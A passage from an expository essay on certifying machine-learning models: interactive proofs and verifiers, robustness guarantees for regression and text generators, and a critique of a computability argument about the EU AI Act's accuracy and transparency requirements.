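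Another approach uses two competing provers to help a verifier choose between two models. *Refereed Learning* (2025) proves a limit on this approach when the verifier sees true labels only for random inputs. In the proof, the true label of one particular input determines which model is better. If that input has a probability of 0.001, a sample of 1,000 random inputs will omit it about 37% of the time, and the provers' contradictory statements do not help. If the verifier could request the true label of an input of its choice, one request would be enough.

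These guarantees concern average error, so they do not rule out an adversarial example near a particular input. Not all of them are defined relative to the best function in a class. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), for example, uses a broader notion of learning, in which both parties ask for statistical averages instead of individual examples.

A proof can also accompany each answer. For example, a model that classifies a number as composite can output two factors, and a short program can multiply them to check the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "self-proving" models, which must prove each answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. This works only where someone can write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers, which widen the range of tasks but require the user to trust a second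 model.

| Subject of the proof | What it certifies | Whose word it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | its behaviour on a stated region | the developer's claims about that behaviour |
| Training program | that the program carries out the intended method | the programmer's |
| Learned function, by interactive proof | an error rate close to the best in its class | the party that trained it |
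| Single answer | that this answer is correct | the model's |

A specification language, such as the one Crook and colleagues have in mind, gives a requirement an exact meaning, so that the customer, the developer and the maker of the verifier all refer to the same claim. It certifies nothing on its own, and someone still has to judge whether the formula expresses what the customer wants.

### Regression and text

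Crook and colleagues chose classifiers to keep the questions simple, and say their framework allows "straight-forward extensions to any desired broader setting". This is largely true for regression, where a model outputs a number. A regression model is a continuous real-valued function, so it can give an output for every input without being constant. On a compact region, a machine can confirm that all outputs lie strictly between two given numbers.

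For example, suppose a model predicts that a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/20 metres to brake. The prediction is 20 metres at 20 metres per second, and ranges from 18.05 to 22.05 metres for speeds between 19 and 21. A machine can confirm that the prediction changes by less than 2.1 metres over this range and refute the claim that it changes by less than 2 metres. It gives no answer only if the limit is exactly 2.05 metres. A model that predicts 20 metres at every speed also passes the 2.1-metre test, so, as with classifiers, robustness does not show that a model is accurate. Training needs more care, because a standard method such as least squares may be discontinuous.

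A text generator's inputs are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts. If the model always halts and a program can check its outputs, every claim about all prompts is decidable, but as with rounded pictures, there are far too many to try each one. Without a limit on length, there are infinitely many prompts, like the natural numbers in the earlier counterexample, and no general procedure can confirm that an output never occurs.

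Many text generators also choose their words at random. This is easy to handle, because the output can be a probability distribution over texts. For a given prompt, a machine can confirm that the probability of getting a text with some checkable property is above p.

The main difficulty is deciding which inputs should count as close. "Take these tablets with food" and "Do not take these tablets with food" differ by only two words but are opposite instructions. "Swallow the pills during a meal" shares almost no words with the first sentence but means nearly the same. If distance is the number of changed words, a small ball contains inputs that require a different answer and leaves out inputs that require the same one. One could instead measure distance with a second model that turns texts into lists of numbers, but then the guarantee depends on whether that model represents meaning correctly.

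Outputs are also hard to compare, because two good answers rarely use identical words. Testing whether the output stays constant is therefore pointless, and a useful test needs a program that recognises when two answers agree in meaning. Extending the theorems to text is mathematically straightforward, since they apply to any computable distance and any semidecidable comparison. But no agreed distance or comparison captures sameness of meaning in text, so a user cannot write down the claim that matters.

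Researchers can try to learn the checker from examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies programs that read a problem and a step-by-step solution and answer YES or NO. In one of its settings, the learner sees random problems with correct solutions and must, with high probability, produce a checker that, on most problems from the same distribution, accepts most correct solutions and no incorrect ones. This guarantee again depends on the distribution, and its proof assumes that a known class of checkers contains a perfect one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person who does the checking may also make mistakes.

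### The argument about the EU AI Act

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the examples. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, argue that some legal demands may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware. Their argument has four premises:

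1. The law demands trustworthy systems, and this includes transparency: the factors that determine a decision must be visible to the people it affects.
2. A transparent system must compute exactly the function that describes the problem, and its output must depend only on the input, not on which approximations of the input it receives.
3. A digital computer can do this only if the function is computable.
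4. Common classification problems with real-valued inputs are not computable.

The second and third premises come from an earlier paper, *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024). Boche, Fono and Kutyniok apply them there to image reconstruction, in which a program recovers a picture from too few measurements, as in magnetic resonance imaging. They cite a proof that no Turing machine can solve certain standard versions of this problem in general. At least one version can be solved in the Blum–Shub–Smale model, which handles real numbers exactly, so they suggest that analog hardware might help. But they acknowledge that physical noise may make such a machine impossible to build.

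The third premise follows from their definitions. The fourth relies on the faulty distance test discussed earlier, but the corrected test still covers many idealised problems.

The second premise is much harder to accept, because explaining a decision is different from making the right one. Suppose a bank rejects everyone whose income and debts fall on one side of a published line. A rejected applicant can see which factors led to the decision, whether or not any program can compute who would have repaid. Conversely, a large neural network computes its own function, so under this definition it is a transparent implementation of that function. Yet the Commission's overview says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok call their condition only a minimum requirement for transparency, but the bank example suggests that a system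 can be transparent without meeting it.

The law also requires less than exact correctness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Their instructions must state how accurate they are, which would make little sense if the law required perfection. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act takes the state of the art into account and allows an acceptable residual risk. They read the cybersecurity rules as recognising that complex models cannot resist every adversarial attack.

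A system can also avoid the failures in the fourth premise by leaving inputs near a boundary unanswered and passing them to a person after a deadline. Article 15 allows backup and fail-safe plans, which could include this one.

Boche and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of trustworthiness is "rather strict" and that their result depends on how one describes the problem. The result does not apply to quantized inputs, although they argue that converting from real values brings the difficulty back. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok add that self-driving cars might become common simply because they have fewer accidents than human drivers, without meeting the computability condition.

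The argument establishes only that no regulator can reasonably demand that a system agree with a sharp rule at every real-valued input. If the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour, no device that receives ever better measurements can always decide whether a car is above the limit, because it may wait forever when the speed is exactly 50. This applies to an ordinary speed camera as much as to a neural network.

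How much testing the law will require is a more practical question for most models. The version of *Article 15* in the collection AI Act Documents gives its effective dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament adopted amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time.

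Nolte and colleagues expect technical standards to settle how providers should measure accuracy and robustness. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) criticised the draft Act for never mentioning that statistical tests are random. Article 15 still sets no minimum number of test cases and no confidence level. A provider could therefore declare 99% accuracy after one error in 100 random tests, even though a system with a true error rate of 4% does at least that well about 9% of the time.
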